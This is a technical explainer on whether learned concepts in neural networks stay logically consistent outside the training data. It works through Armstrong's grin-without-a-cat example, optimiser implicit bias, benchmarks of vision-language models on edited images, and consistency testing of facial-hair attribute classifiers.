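# Do learned concepts stay logically consistent outside the training data?

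## What it means to keep a constraint, and why training data cannot guarantee it

A neural network can learn to recognise many concepts from the same images, and some of those concepts are logically related. A grin belongs to a face, for example, and a man with a moustache is not clean-shaven. Ordinary training does not require the network's outputs to respect these relations. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, described the problem in 2020 with a very small model that has three detectors. C is true if there is a cat in the scene, N is the number of legs on the cat, and G is true if the cat is grinning. If there is no cat, there can be no cat legs and no grin. But if a network has learned to compute C, N and G from images, some input may well make it output that G is true and C is false.

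"If there is a grin, there is a cat" is a constraint, a statement linking several concepts that holds for everything in the world, or in the part of it being modelled. A set of outputs that breaks a constraint is a violation, and the violation rate is the share of tested inputs on which at least one constraint breaks. Leaving the leg count aside, Armstrong's network is a multi-label classifier, which gives a separate yes-or-no answer for each of several concepts on one input. The same constraint applies to a generative model, which produces new images, videos or sequences resembling its training data. A picture of a grin without a cat is then a violation, and the violation rate is the share of generated samples that break at least one constraint.

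Contradictions can also occur in a network's internal representation, the vector of activations that it computes for each input and derives its outputs from. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to detect concepts in this vector. A probe for "cat" and a probe for "grin" can contradict each other just as two output detectors can.

### What a perfect fit leaves open

Let P be the training distribution, the probability distribution from which the training examples are drawn. Let c(x) be the true list of concept values for an input x, so that a grinning cat has the list (cat, grin). A constraint φ is a condition on such lists. The data satisfy φ if φ(c(x)) holds with probability 1 when x is drawn from P.

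Suppose that training succeeds completely, so that the model f reproduces c(x) on every input that P can produce. This set of inputs is called the support of P. Then f also keeps φ on the support, because f(x) and c(x) are the same list there. The guarantee does not extend further, because training minimises an average loss over P, and inputs outside the support have zero weight in that average. If f were changed to break φ on every input outside the support, the expected loss would stay the same, and so would the results on a held-out test set drawn from P.

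The model's architecture and training method still determine its outputs outside the support of the training data. The architecture determines which functions the model can compute, and the training method determines which of those that fit the data equally well it ends up computing. Either may happen to extend the constraint beyond the support, but the data does not guarantee it.

Few real distributions sharply separate possible inputs from impossible ones, so it is more useful to consider off-distribution inputs, which the training distribution P would produce rarely or never. If P produces an input once in a billion draws, the model's output on that input has almost no effect on the average loss, so nearly the same argument applies.

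Machine-learning researchers call the general problem underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar average loss on the training distribution. This becomes a problem when those predictors generalise differently to other distributions. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines underspecification by the number of ways one procedure can fit the data and still produce different predictions elsewhere. For a constraint, it matters how many of these predictors keep it outside the support of the training distribution and how many break it.

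Models that fit the training data equally well can differ widely in how often they keep a constraint outside it, as *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) showed with a toy language. Each valid sequence is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, so it meets two constraints: the counts match, and no a follows a b. The prompt "abaa" has probability zero in training because it already breaks the order constraint, but a model can still balance the counts by adding two b's. The team trained a Transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, to the minimal test loss. On invalid prompts of length 8, it balanced the counts 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs, compared with zero for an untrained model. The team then trained two more models with an extra loss term on such prompts, using helpful examples for one and poisoned examples for the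 other. Both reached the same minimal test loss as the original but balanced the counts at very different rates, so the 43.7% came from the architecture and the training method.

The argument does not depend on an exact zero. Reizinger and colleagues studied a different ability, learning a task from examples in the prompt. They took a distribution that has this ability and constructed another that lacks it but is arbitrarily close to the first, by the usual measure of distance between distributions. The construction requires a prompt long enough to be sufficiently rare.

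A sequence model's implicit world model is the set of states and rules that its behaviour implies. For example, if a model's continuations always balance the a's and b's, its behaviour implies a running count, whether or not the network stores one. A sequence model is sound if it never continues a valid sequence with an invalid step. A sound model may still do anything after an invalid sequence, such as "abaa".

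### A grin without a cat, worked out in full

Armstrong's case fits into two dimensions. Describe each image by two numbers, (curve, fur): how strongly it contains a mouth-like curve, and how much fur it contains. The training data have three points:

- (1,1), a grinning cat
- (0,1), a plain cat
- (0,0), no cat

The fourth corner of the square, (1,0), is a grin-shaped curve with no fur. It never occurs.

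A linear detector multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and a constant to get a score, and outputs "yes" if the score is positive. Many linear detectors classify the three points correctly. The maximum-margin detector is the one whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. It has the smallest sum of squared weights among the detectors that score at least 1 on every "yes" point and at most −1 on every "no" point.

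For the cat detector, the plain cat requires fur weight + constant ≥ 1, and the empty scene requires −constant ≥ 1. Adding these gives a fur weight of at least 2. With a fur weight of 2 and a constant of −1, the grinning cat already scores 1, so the curve weight can be zero and the cat score is 2·fur − 1. The grin detector has to separate (1,1) from (0,1), which differ only in the curve, and the same steps give a grin score of 2·curve − 1.

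Both detectors classify every example in the data correctly. The features they use also seem sensible, since the cat detector uses only fur and the grin detector only the mouth. At the missing corner (1,0), the cat score is −1 and the grin score is +1. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−score), turns these into probabilities of 0.27 for cat and 0.73 for grin. If the two outputs are independent, the probability of "grin without cat" is 0.73 × (1 − 0.27), or about 0.53.

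These probabilities violate the constraint even without the independence assumption. A grin requires a cat, so the grin cannot be more probable than the cat. Any joint distribution with a grin probability of 0.73 and a cat probability of 0.27 must assign a probability of at least 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 to a grin without a cat.

This classifier's violation rate is zero on the training distribution, 25% on the four corners of the square weighted equally, and 100% on the corner (1,0) alone. A violation rate therefore means little unless we know which inputs it was measured on.

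Other detectors also fit the training data. The cat detector "curve + fur above 0.5" classifies all three training points correctly and outputs "cat" at the missing corner, (1,0). The grin detector "curve + fur above 1.5" also classifies all three correctly, accepting only the grinning cat. The two cat detectors and two grin detectors make four pairs. All four are correct on the training data, and between them they give every possible combination of answers at (1,0).

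| Cat detector | Grin detector | Output at (1,0) | Constraint at (1,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| fur > 0.5 | curve > 0.5 | grin, no cat | broken |
| curve + fur > 0.5 | curve > 0.5 | grin, cat | kept |
| fur > 0.5 | curve + fur > 1.5 | no grin, no cat | kept |
| curve + fur > 0.5 | curve + fur > 1.5 | no grin, cat | kept |

Three of the four pairs keep the constraint. The maximum-margin pair, which is the tidiest, breaks it. The pair "curve + fur > 0.5" and "curve > 0.5" keeps the constraint because its cat detector counts a grin as evidence of a cat, though people who work on robust classifiers usually try to train away such borrowed cues.

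An output can keep the constraint and still be wrong. If the thing at (1,0) is a banana, the correct output is "no grin, no cat", and the other two consistent pairs are wrong.

A different output layer makes the violation impossible. It replaces the two separate detectors with a softmax over the three states that really occur: grinning cat, plain cat and no cat. The softmax turns three scores into three probabilities that sum to 1. The probability of a grin is that of "grinning cat", and the probability of a cat is that of "grinning cat" plus that of "plain cat", so a cat is always at least as probable as a grin, whatever the input or weights. At the missing corner, the maximum-margin version of the softmax gives 0.47 to "grinning cat", 0.47 to "no cat" and 0.06 to "plain cat". These probabilities leave the state quite uncertain but satisfy the constraint. However, someone has to list the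 possible states in advance, which is easy for three states but infeasible for the combinations of forty attributes. Other ways of building constraints into a model try to avoid that list.

The softmax is an extreme case, in which the architecture alone determines whether the constraint is kept. Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, looked for milder effects by training five architectures on six artificial languages, each defined by two rules. They then gave the models prompts that already broke one rule and checked whether the completions kept the other. In one language, every sequence starts with b and contains an even number of a's, and the prompts broke the first rule by starting with a. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, kept the number of a's even in 86% of cases. Mamba, a more recent alternative to the Transformer, did so in 59% and the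 Transformer in 45%, where chance is 50%. The three had nearly identical test losses, at 0.276, 0.274 and 0.277 respectively.

The ranking changed on the languages that require matching counts or brackets, where the Transformer did best, so no architecture was best overall. Mészáros and colleagues report the highest accuracy that each model reached, which makes all of them look better. In the even-count language, the Transformer and Mamba also did badly on valid prompts, so the gap is not purely an off-support effect. The Transformer's result varied widely over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.46, which suggests that even the random starting point affects the outcome.

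### Why gradient descent tends towards the maximum margin

Plain gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. It heads for the maximum-margin pair, even though the loss has no term for the margin or the size of the weights. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves this for linear classifiers on data that some linear boundary separates perfectly.

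Their argument starts from the shape of the logistic loss. An example with score u on the correct side contributes roughly e^−u once u is large. This is never zero, so no finite weights minimise the loss, and the weights grow without limit. As they grow, the contributions of the examples shrink at very different speeds. Suppose one example lies twice as far from the boundary as another. When the nearer one contributes e^−10, the farther one contributes e^−20, about 22,000 times less. Soon only the examples nearest the boundary move the weights, and the weight vector becomes, up to scale, a sum of those examples with non-negative coefficients. This condition characterises the maximum-margin solution. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as a growing weight norm together with a slow rotation towards the maximum-margin direction.

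The theorem applies to linear detectors without a constant term. The usual way to add a constant is as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1. This generally changes the solution slightly, because the constant then counts towards the size of the weights, but in the cat example the detectors stay the same.

As longer training increases the weights, the classifier looks more consistent on the training data but assigns a higher probability to the contradiction at the missing corner, (1,0). The probability of "grin without cat" there, again assuming independence, is 0.53 when the detectors' nearest training points score exactly ±1, and tripling all the weights raises it to 0.91. The same change lowers the probability at the empty scene, (0,0), from 0.20 to 0.05. Soudry and colleagues observed a related effect in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR10, a standard set of small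 photographs. Between epochs 50 and 4000, the share of validation images it misclassified fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the validation loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18. The theory attributes the higher loss to growing confidence in the remaining mistakes.

However, the weights only approach this limit, and they do so slowly. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, but the direction of the weights approaches its limit at a rate of only about 1/log t. For some exceptional datasets, including the cat example, Soudry and colleagues could guarantee only a slightly slower rate. A real training run therefore stops well short of the limit, and where it stops can affect whether the classifier keeps the constraint. If the cat detector starts from zero weights, the first steps raise the curve weight along with the fur weight, since the grinning cat has both features.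 With small steps, there is then a period when the detector classifies all three training points correctly and still outputs "cat" at (1,0). A classifier stopped during this period would keep the constraint by luck, but with further training the constant falls far enough to change the answer.

The margin that training maximises depends on the optimiser. Adam, the default method for most deep networks, scales the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's gradient. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that on separable data Adam maximises a margin that measures the weights by their largest entry instead of by the sum of their squares. The two cat detectors, "fur above 0.5" and "curve + fur above 0.5", both reach the maximum of this margin, as does every detector in between, so the theorem does not determine which of them Adam finds.

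Adam without its running averages does break the tie. This simplified version is sign descent, which moves every weight by the same fixed amount at each step and uses only the sign of the gradient. In the cat detector the gradient always favours a larger curve weight and a larger fur weight, so the two rise from zero at the same rate. The constant settles near minus half of either weight, and the result is "curve + fur above 0.5". This detector keeps the constraint, whereas gradient descent on the same three points with the same loss ends at the one that breaks it.

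*Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) proves that on some datasets, Adam converges to the same maximum-margin solution as gradient descent when it processes one example at a time, so Adam is not necessarily the safer choice.

The theory for networks with hidden layers is weaker but reaches similar conclusions. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied networks in which scaling all the weights scales the output by a fixed power. They covered Adam and Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, and again each optimiser is biased towards maximising its own margin. They prove that if the direction of the weights converges, it converges to a point that satisfies the local conditions for a maximum, though this may not be the best solution overall. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous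 Deep Networks* (2025) extends the result for gradient descent to a large class of networks closer to those used in practice.

In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small two-layer networks on artificial clusters in which two features carried information about the class. With gradient descent, every neuron aligned with one feature, and the boundary between classes was a straight line. With Adam, the neurons spread over both features, and the boundary bent, close to the best possible one. On several benchmarks with misleading cues, including the face dataset CelebA, training with Adam also gave higher accuracy on the group of images classified least accurately.

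*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) tested optimisers on handwritten digits with an added telltale pixel. Stochastic gradient descent beat Muon when the pixel was faint, because its preference for the dominant feature helped, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright. Both works measured accuracy, not contradictions between outputs. They show that the optimiser changes which features a detector uses, but whether that makes "grin without cat" more or less common in a large network would need a separate test.

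### New combinations and unfamiliar inputs

The corner (1,0) is only mildly outside the support, because a curve of 1 and a fur value of 0 each occur in the training data, just never together. Armstrong's examples of the jackal-headed god Anubis and the dragon are of this kind, since they combine familiar parts in a way that doesn't occur in the world. The input (1,−2) is further outside, because no training example has a fur value near −2. But if a network computes "curve" and "fur" internally, an odd enough image might produce such a value.

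A classifier can keep the constraint on every unseen combination of familiar values and still break it farther out. The pair "curve + fur > 0.5" for cat and "curve > 0.5" for grin keeps the constraint at the missing corner and at every other input whose fur value is zero or more. But at (1,−2) the sum is −1, so the outputs are "grin" and "no cat", which violates the constraint. The pair "fur > 0.5" for cat and "curve + fur > 1.5" for grin fails at (3,0). Of the four pairs in the table, only "curve + fur > 0.5" for cat with "curve + fur > 1.5" for grin keeps the constraint on the whole plane. To do so, the region where the grin detector fires must lie entirely inside the region where the cat detector fires, which requires two straight boundaries to be parallel.

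Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, drew the same distinction for misleading cues. Their classifiers learned from data in which a cue, such as grass behind a cow or sand behind a camel, took only two values. At test time the cue could switch between those values or take a value outside them. In their setting, vulnerability to both changes depended on a single quantity, how strongly the classifier relied on the cue. They also showed that linear classifiers trained by gradient descent can rely on the cue even when another feature predicts the label perfectly. A constraint violation instead depends on how two detectors' weights align with each other, and no single measure of reliance on the curve or on the fur would have predicted the failures at (1,−2) and (3,0).

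Test designers can list unseen combinations of features. Two yes-or-no features have four combinations, ten have 1,024, and the constraint indicates which ones the data must lack. Inputs unlike anything in the data cannot be listed this way, so testers who want them often use adversarial inputs, which are found by deliberately searching for a model's failures. One example is a slightly altered image of a pig that a classifier labels an airliner. In real images, whether an input is a new combination or unlike anything in the data also depends on how it is described. A photograph of a hairless cat is an unremarkable combination when described by its ears, whiskers and skin, but may be very unfamiliar when described by the features the network has learned.

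In both cases, the constraint is easier to test than accuracy because the test doesn't require correct labels. To measure a classifier's accuracy at (1,−2), someone must decide whether the input there is a cat, and there may be no good answer. But the output "grin, no cat" is wrong whatever the input is, because it violates the constraint.

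## Choosing which constraints a model should keep

In Armstrong's model, the output "grin, no cat" is always wrong, because G can be true only of a cat. Many other statements that hold throughout a training set can have exceptions outside it. Every dog in a collection of pet photographs may have four legs, but a model that outputs "dog, three legs" for a picture of a dog that lost a leg is correct. So before producing any strange inputs, a tester has to ask why each candidate constraint holds and whether a strange input could be a genuine exception to it.

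### Four reasons why a constraint can hold

Some constraints are true by definition. A goatee is a beard, so no picture can show a goatee without a beard. If a classifier outputs "goatee, no beard", at least one of the answers is wrong. The violation shows that the two detectors rely on different features, as the cat and grin detectors did, though it doesn't show which of them failed. This inference can fail if the labels don't follow the definition. If annotators used "beard" only for full beards, the model may have learned their usage correctly. Some labels in CelebA do contradict each other.

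Other constraints are rules of a formal system. In chess, bishops move diagonally, so a model that moves one straight ahead from a legal but very unusual position has learned something other than the rules. Moves from an illegal position are harder to interpret. If the board has three white kings, the rule for moving a bishop is still clear, but it is unclear which king White has to keep out of check. A violation in an illegal position is informative only if the tester can still apply the rule, as with the unbroken second rule in the test by Mészáros and colleagues.

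Physical laws have no exceptions in the world, but images and videos can show them being broken. A cup released in mid-air falls, but in a film played backwards it rises, and a model that describes it as rising is correct. A video generator that produces the same rising cup when the user wanted a realistic scene has made an error. Everyday statements of physical laws also leave out conditions. For example, the rule that a released cup falls doesn't hold on a space station, where the cup floats.

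Mere regularities, such as "dogs have four legs", have exceptions in the world. An output that violates such a regularity on an unusual input is not evidence of a fault, and it may be the only correct answer.

The same two concepts can be linked in more than one of these ways. In Armstrong's model, "no cat, therefore no cat legs" is true by definition, but "a cat, therefore four legs" would be a regularity.

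### Free combination and the grin without a cat

People can easily picture a blue banana, and a useful model should be able to describe or draw one. Armstrong's examples are more extreme. One uses four yes-or-no concepts: living human head, living human body, living jackal head and living jackal body. In the real world, each head comes with its own kind of body. Setting "human body" and "jackal head" to true and the other two to false gives the god Anubis. Another example is a dragon, a lizard that is huge, flies, breathes fire and has human-level intelligence. No real animal has all these features, but the combination is easy to imagine. Dreams combine things even more freely, in ways that no longer make sense on waking.

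A model that enforced every regularity in its training data could not represent exceptions such as a blue banana or the jackal-headed god Anubis. If it treats every concept as independent, it can represent these, but it can also output impossible combinations, such as a goatee without a beard or the Cheshire Cat's grin without the cat.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, suggested how human imagination might manage both. He thinks the neocortex holds many small generative models and joins two of them only if they are compatible. "Falling" and "stationary" make opposite predictions about the same variables, so nobody can imagine a falling stationary rock. People can imagine a spinning rubber wine glass because "rubber" is about texture, "wine glass" about shape and function, and "spinning" about motion.

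This conjecture about the brain isn't supported by an experiment, and the blue banana is hard for it to explain. "Blue" and "banana" predict different colours, so they can combine only if yellow is a default that can be overridden. The absence of motion can't be overridden in "stationary" without making the word meaningless. Byrnes's account allows for this difference, since he says imagination stops only where the contradiction becomes unacceptable. But the mechanism must then distinguish default predictions from those that are part of the concept, which is the same problem the tester faces.

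At least for definitions, a model can in principle combine concepts freely and still keep the constraints between them. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, treat some concepts as conjunctions, so that "ice" is "water" and "solid". Each part can then combine freely with other parts, and "ice is water" still holds because removing "water" also removes "ice". They tested five image networks on 18 artificial classes, each made of three such parts. The parts passed tests of being reusable and separately removable, but the networks failed the test of whether removing a part changed the predicted class as it should. The study therefore gives better evidence that the parts combine freely than that the classes depend on them, as a definitional constraint requires.

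Whether "grin, no cat" is an error depends on what the label "grin" means. If it means "a cat is grinning here", as in Armstrong's model, the output contradicts itself. If it means "the picture contains a grinning mouth", the output can be correct. In *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, for example, the Cheshire Cat fades until only its grin is left, and "grin, no cat" would accurately describe a drawing of that grin.

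Ordinary photographs fit both meanings, so the tester has to choose one and state it. Even under the lenient meaning, "grin, no cat" is wrong if the picture contains no grin.

### The impossible and the inconceivable

The four-way division is of little use unless people can apply it. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, tested a related distinction, between events that are impossible in our world and events that make no sense in any world. They wrote 70 openings such as "baking a cake inside" and gave each four endings, such as "an oven" (probable), "an airfryer" (improbable), "a freezer" (impossible) and "a sigh" (inconceivable). In the first experiment, 149 people sorted the phrases into these four categories, with the inconceivable one labelled "nonsense". Their answers matched the researchers' category for 96% of probable events, 55% of improbable, 63% of impossible and 83%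 of inconceivable ones. Guessing would give 25%. Most mistakes were between adjacent categories. People called 24% of the impossible events nonsense and 16% of the inconceivable ones impossible.

In the second experiment, 50 people rated how likely each event was on a slider from 0 to 100. Probable events averaged 92.2 and improbable ones 45.6, but impossible and inconceivable events averaged 5.0 and 4.2, with no statistically detectable difference between them. People therefore distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones without perceiving a difference in likelihood. Researchers who want annotators to sort candidate constraints would do better to ask what sort of exception would be needed, since asking how likely an exception is will lump the impossible and the inconceivable together.

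The third experiment used language models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to Llama 3 with 70 billion. Hu and colleagues measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model assigns to an ending given the opening. In all five neural models, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable endings. Word frequency does not explain this, since the inconceivable endings were on average more common phrases, which should have lowered their surprisal. A baseline that only counts word sequences in a corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens did not reliably separate the four categories. In OLMo-7B, which the team followed through training, the gap between impossible and inconceivable endings appeared before the gap between improbable and impossible ones.

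So language models do learn something from text alone about the difference between the impossible and the inconceivable. But using surprisal to sort constraints would be rash. The two groups of phrases differ only on average, and surprisal varied widely within each. All the inconceivable phrases also put an abstract noun in the place of a physical thing, which is a different kind of violation from a goatee without a beard. Readers can also make sense of many of these phrases by reinterpreting them. For example, "washing your hair with applause" works as a metaphor. Hu and colleagues leave open whether the inconceivable differs from the impossible in kind or only in degree.

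### Models that keep a regularity they should drop

A model can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping to a regularity when the input plainly breaks it. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested this on vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. They had an image generator draw well-known animals from the side and then add one leg to each. After discarding unclear pictures by hand, they had 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals, and asked the models "How many legs does this animal have?" Five leading models at the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, gave the correct answer 2.12% of the time on average. The same models scored 100% on unedited pictures of familiar subjects.

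The benchmark has six other tasks, including altered logos, flags and chessboards. Across all seven, accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of the answers matched what common knowledge would suggest. One task removed or replaced a piece on a chessboard set up for the start of a game. The models counted the pieces correctly only about a quarter of the time, even though a missing knight breaks no rule of the game and strong players used to start without one to give weaker opponents an advantage.

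The failure on legs seems to arise after the vision encoders, the components that turn the image into vectors. A linear probe on these encoders recovered the leg count with 95.26% accuracy, so the correct number was available but the answer did not reflect it. Removing the background raised accuracy over the whole benchmark to 38.14%, which suggests that recognising the familiar subject triggers the familiar answer. The benchmark isn't trivial for people, who scored between about 45% and 96% under time pressure.

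These models would have scored high on consistency if the test had treated "dogs have four legs" as a constraint and "dog, five legs" as a violation.

Results from 2026 are better but uneven. In *CDH-Bench*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) built 300 pairs of generated images. Each pair has one ordinary image and one with an anomaly, such as a sixth finger, a blue banana or a mouse hunting a cat. They asked eight models the same question about both images in each pair.

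| Model | Yes/no, ordinary | Yes/no, anomalous | Multiple choice, ordinary | Multiple choice, anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 87.67% | 90.33% | 89.00% | 81.67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.33% | 63.67% | 94.65% | 58.86% |
| Average drop, eight models | | 16.39 points | | 25.20 points |

In the multiple-choice questions, one of the three wrong options was the answer that common sense suggests. If errors were spread evenly, a third would fall on that option, but in every model more than half did. Gemini appears immune on the yes/no questions, but this may reflect a tendency to answer "no", a possibility Chen and colleagues raise. The questions have the form "Does the chicken have 2 wings and not 6 wings?", so "no" is always correct for the anomalous image, and a model with that tendency would score higher on that image and lower on the ordinary one. Some items also ask about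 properties that an image can hardly show, such as the density of a piece of foam.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested only counting, mostly with small numbers, and gave people the same test as the models. Its 554 edited images include a rabbit with four ears and a car with six wheels. People chose the right count on 98.9% of the ordinary images and 97.5% of the edited ones. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% and 49.5%, and in 77% of their errors on edited images they gave the usual count. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary images, 96.9%, but fell to 47.5% on edited ones. Mythical creatures were the second-hardest category, at 29%, so a regularity can override what is in the picture even when it isn't about real animals.

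These scores come from models with reasoning switched off. Switching it on in four of them raised accuracy on edited images by only 3.8 points, and warning the models that some images were altered raised it by 4.3.

Some newer models may do much better. AnotherWrapper, a website that collects benchmark scores, lists 83.6% for ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro on the 2025 benchmark, where the best of the original five models reached 20.25%. The 83.6% figure is second-hand and deserves little weight until someone confirms it.

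*When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (2026) points out that the expectations that mislead a model on strange images also support correct answers on ordinary ones, so weakening them everywhere may reduce errors on strange images but add errors on ordinary ones.

### A rule for selecting constraints

For each candidate constraint, the tester should first write down what each label means, and in particular whether it describes the world or only what the image shows. The tester should then try hard to describe an exception.

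- If every exception requires a word to change its meaning, the constraint applies to any input.
- If exceptions occur only in drawings, trick films or fiction, it applies to outputs that are supposed to be about real scenes.
- If it is a rule of a formal system, it applies wherever the rule still has a definite meaning.
- If the world contains exceptions, it should not count as a constraint at all. It can still supply test images of the five-legged kind, on which the model ought to break it.

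Looking for exceptions to a constraint is worth some effort. A man with a ring of blond hair around a bald crown is an exception to "Nobody is both bald and blond", even though that statement looks like a definition. "Nobody is bald and has a fringe over the forehead" is a safer constraint.

Hidden parts create a further difficulty. The constraint "every head is either bald or has hair of some colour" is true of heads, but it can fail for labels that record only what the image shows. For a man in a woolly hat, the correct answer is then "no" to "bald" and "no" to every hair colour, and a test would wrongly report a violation. The constraint about the fringe still holds, because hiding a part can turn a "yes" into a "no" but can't make two incompatible features visible at once. For the same reason, "a dog's tail, therefore a dog" still holds, but "a dog, therefore a tail" does not, since the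 tail may be hidden.

When labels describe the person instead of the image, annotators have to guess what is under a hat, and they may guess differently for different labels. "Bald" is especially risky because it describes an absence of hair, so an annotator who sees no hair may apply the label.

Occlusion may also account for some of the counting errors. When Alzahrani and colleagues removed a part, for example by giving a four-legged animal three legs, models returned the usual count in 64–67% of cases, against 22–36% when the edit added parts. The team attributes this to missing parts being easier to overlook. But in an ordinary photograph, an animal with three visible legs usually has a fourth behind the others, and the models were asked how many the animal has. The team guarded against this by checking by hand that the edited regions were fully visible. Testers of face classifiers can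 also guard against it by leaving out images in which the relevant part is hidden or by allowing "cannot tell" as an answer.

| Candidate constraint | Why it holds | Where breaking it is an error |
|---|---|---|
| A goatee is a beard | Definition | Any input |
| Nobody is bald and has a fringe | Definition | Any input, hats included |
| Every head is bald or has hair of some colour | Definition | Only where the scalp is visible, if labels record what the image shows |
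| A bishop moves diagonally | Rule of chess | Any position where the rule still applies |
| A released cup falls | Physical law | Realistic scenes under ordinary gravity |
| A dog has four legs | Regularity | Nowhere |

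## Testing classifiers for contradictory labels

To test a multi-label classifier for contradictory labels, a tester first writes each constraint as a propositional rule, which joins labels with "and", "or" and "not" so that a program can check it. For example, "a goatee is a beard" becomes "not goatee, or beard". The tester then runs the classifier on images from a new source. The classifier gives each label a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold, often 0.5, turns the scores into yes-or-no answers. The tester counts how many images get answers that break at least one rule. The images don't need to be labeled beforehand, so the test can be very large.

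If the images have labels, the tester can also compute consistency-adjusted accuracy, the share of correct answers when every answer on a contradictory image counts as wrong.

### Why ordinary accuracy hides contradictions

Suppose a classifier decides whether the labels "no beard" and "moustache" apply to each of 100 photographs of men. As in CelebA, a moustache counts as a beard, so the two labels can't both be true. The classifier wrongly adds "moustache" to five photos of clean-shaven men and "no beard" to five photos of men with moustaches, and makes no other errors. It gets 190 of the 200 answers right, so its accuracy is 95%. But those ten photos have both labels, so the violation rate is 10% and the consistency-adjusted accuracy is 90%.

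If both labels were wrong on the same five photos, accuracy would still be 95%, but the labels would never contradict each other. The classifier would have mistaken five clean-shaven men for men with moustaches, or the reverse.

Adding 38 labels that the classifier always gets right hides the problem further. Ordinary accuracy rises to 99.75%, while the violation rate stays at 10% and adjusted accuracy at 90%.

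Some studies report both accuracies but not the violation rate. If A is the ordinary accuracy, A′ the adjusted accuracy and v the violation rate on the same images, then A − A′ ≤ v ≤ 1 − A′. The lower limit holds because discarding an image's answers lowers accuracy by at most that image's share of the total. The upper limit holds because a contradictory image contributes nothing to A′. In the example with two labels, the limits are 5% and 10%, and v is 10%.

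### Facial hair and the missing answers

Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2023) ran this test on face classifiers in *Logical Consistency and Greater Descriptive Power for Facial Hair Attribute Learning*. Their dataset, FH37K, contains 37,565 images. Of these, 4,274 come from WebFace260M, a very large collection of face photographs, and the rest come from CelebA. Annotators marked 22 attributes covering beard area, beard length, moustache, sideburns and baldness. A new annotator who relabelled 1,000 images agreed with about 94% of the original labels.

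There are three types of rules. An exclusion rule forbids two labels from both being true, such as "clean shaven" and "short beard". Under a dependency rule, one label requires another. An exhaustiveness rule requires exactly one label in a group to be true. The beard-area group, for example, consists of "clean shaven", "chin area", "side to side" and "information not visible". The last label keeps the rule valid when a scarf covers the chin.

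A classifier can therefore fail by giving incompatible answers, which Wu and colleagues call impossible predictions, or by answering "no" to every label in a group, which they call incomplete predictions. They trained ResNet50, a standard image network, with several losses and tested the resulting models on 603,910 images of the first 30,000 people in one part of WebFace260M. The standard loss, binary cross-entropy, scores each label separately. MOON and focal loss are alternatives for data in which most labels are "no". MOON reweights the rarer answers, and focal loss gives more weight to hard examples.

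The table gives results for networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large general image collection. The two accuracy columns come from the FH37K test set, and the other columns come from WebFace260M. "Filling in" is a repair step described below.

| Training method | Accuracy | Adjusted accuracy | Incomplete | Impossible | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 90.22% | 53.29% | 240,761 | 6,001 | 40.86% |
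| MOON | 88.96% | 46.46% | 31,512 | 313,044 | 57.05% |
| Focal loss | 89.84% | 39.96% | 339,136 | 1,295 | 56.37% |
| Standard + LCP loss | 90.63% | 42.86% | 307,576 | 300 | 50.98% |
| Standard, filling in at test | | 88.83% | 0 | 11,134 | 1.84% |
| MOON, filling in at test | | 49.39% | 0 | 330,115 | 54.66% |
| Focal, filling in at test | | 88.10% | 0 | 14,007 | 2.32% |
| Standard + LCP, filling in at test | | 89.46% | 0 | 6,083 | 1.01% |
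| Standard + LCP, filling in during training and test | 90.90% | 89.89% | 0 | 5,595 | 0.93% |

Ordinary accuracy is close to 90% for every method, but adjusted accuracy falls as low as 40%. Most of the violations are missing answers. With the standard loss, only 1% of the WebFace260M images received incompatible labels, while 40% lacked an answer in some group. MOON gave incompatible labels to 52% of the images because it encourages "yes" answers. A tester should report the two kinds of failure separately, since omitting a label because its score was 0.45 is a much milder fault than labeling a man both clean-shaven and bearded.

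The LCP ("logically consistent prediction") loss penalises broken exclusion and dependency rules. The penalty is (P_ex + 24(1 − P_d))², where P_ex is how often a "yes" on one label comes with a "yes" on a label it excludes, and P_d is how often a "yes" comes with a "yes" on the label it requires. The total loss weights this penalty and the standard loss equally. The published formula computes both rates from thresholded answers. A hard threshold has zero gradient almost everywhere, so the penalty can affect gradient descent only through a smoother approximation, which the formula doesn't show.

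Adding the LCP loss reduced impossible predictions from 6,001 to 300. But it raised incomplete ones from 240,761 to 307,576, and accuracy on the labels that should be "yes" fell from 63.73% to 58.15%. The loss doesn't penalize incomplete predictions, so a classifier can reduce it by answering "yes" less often.

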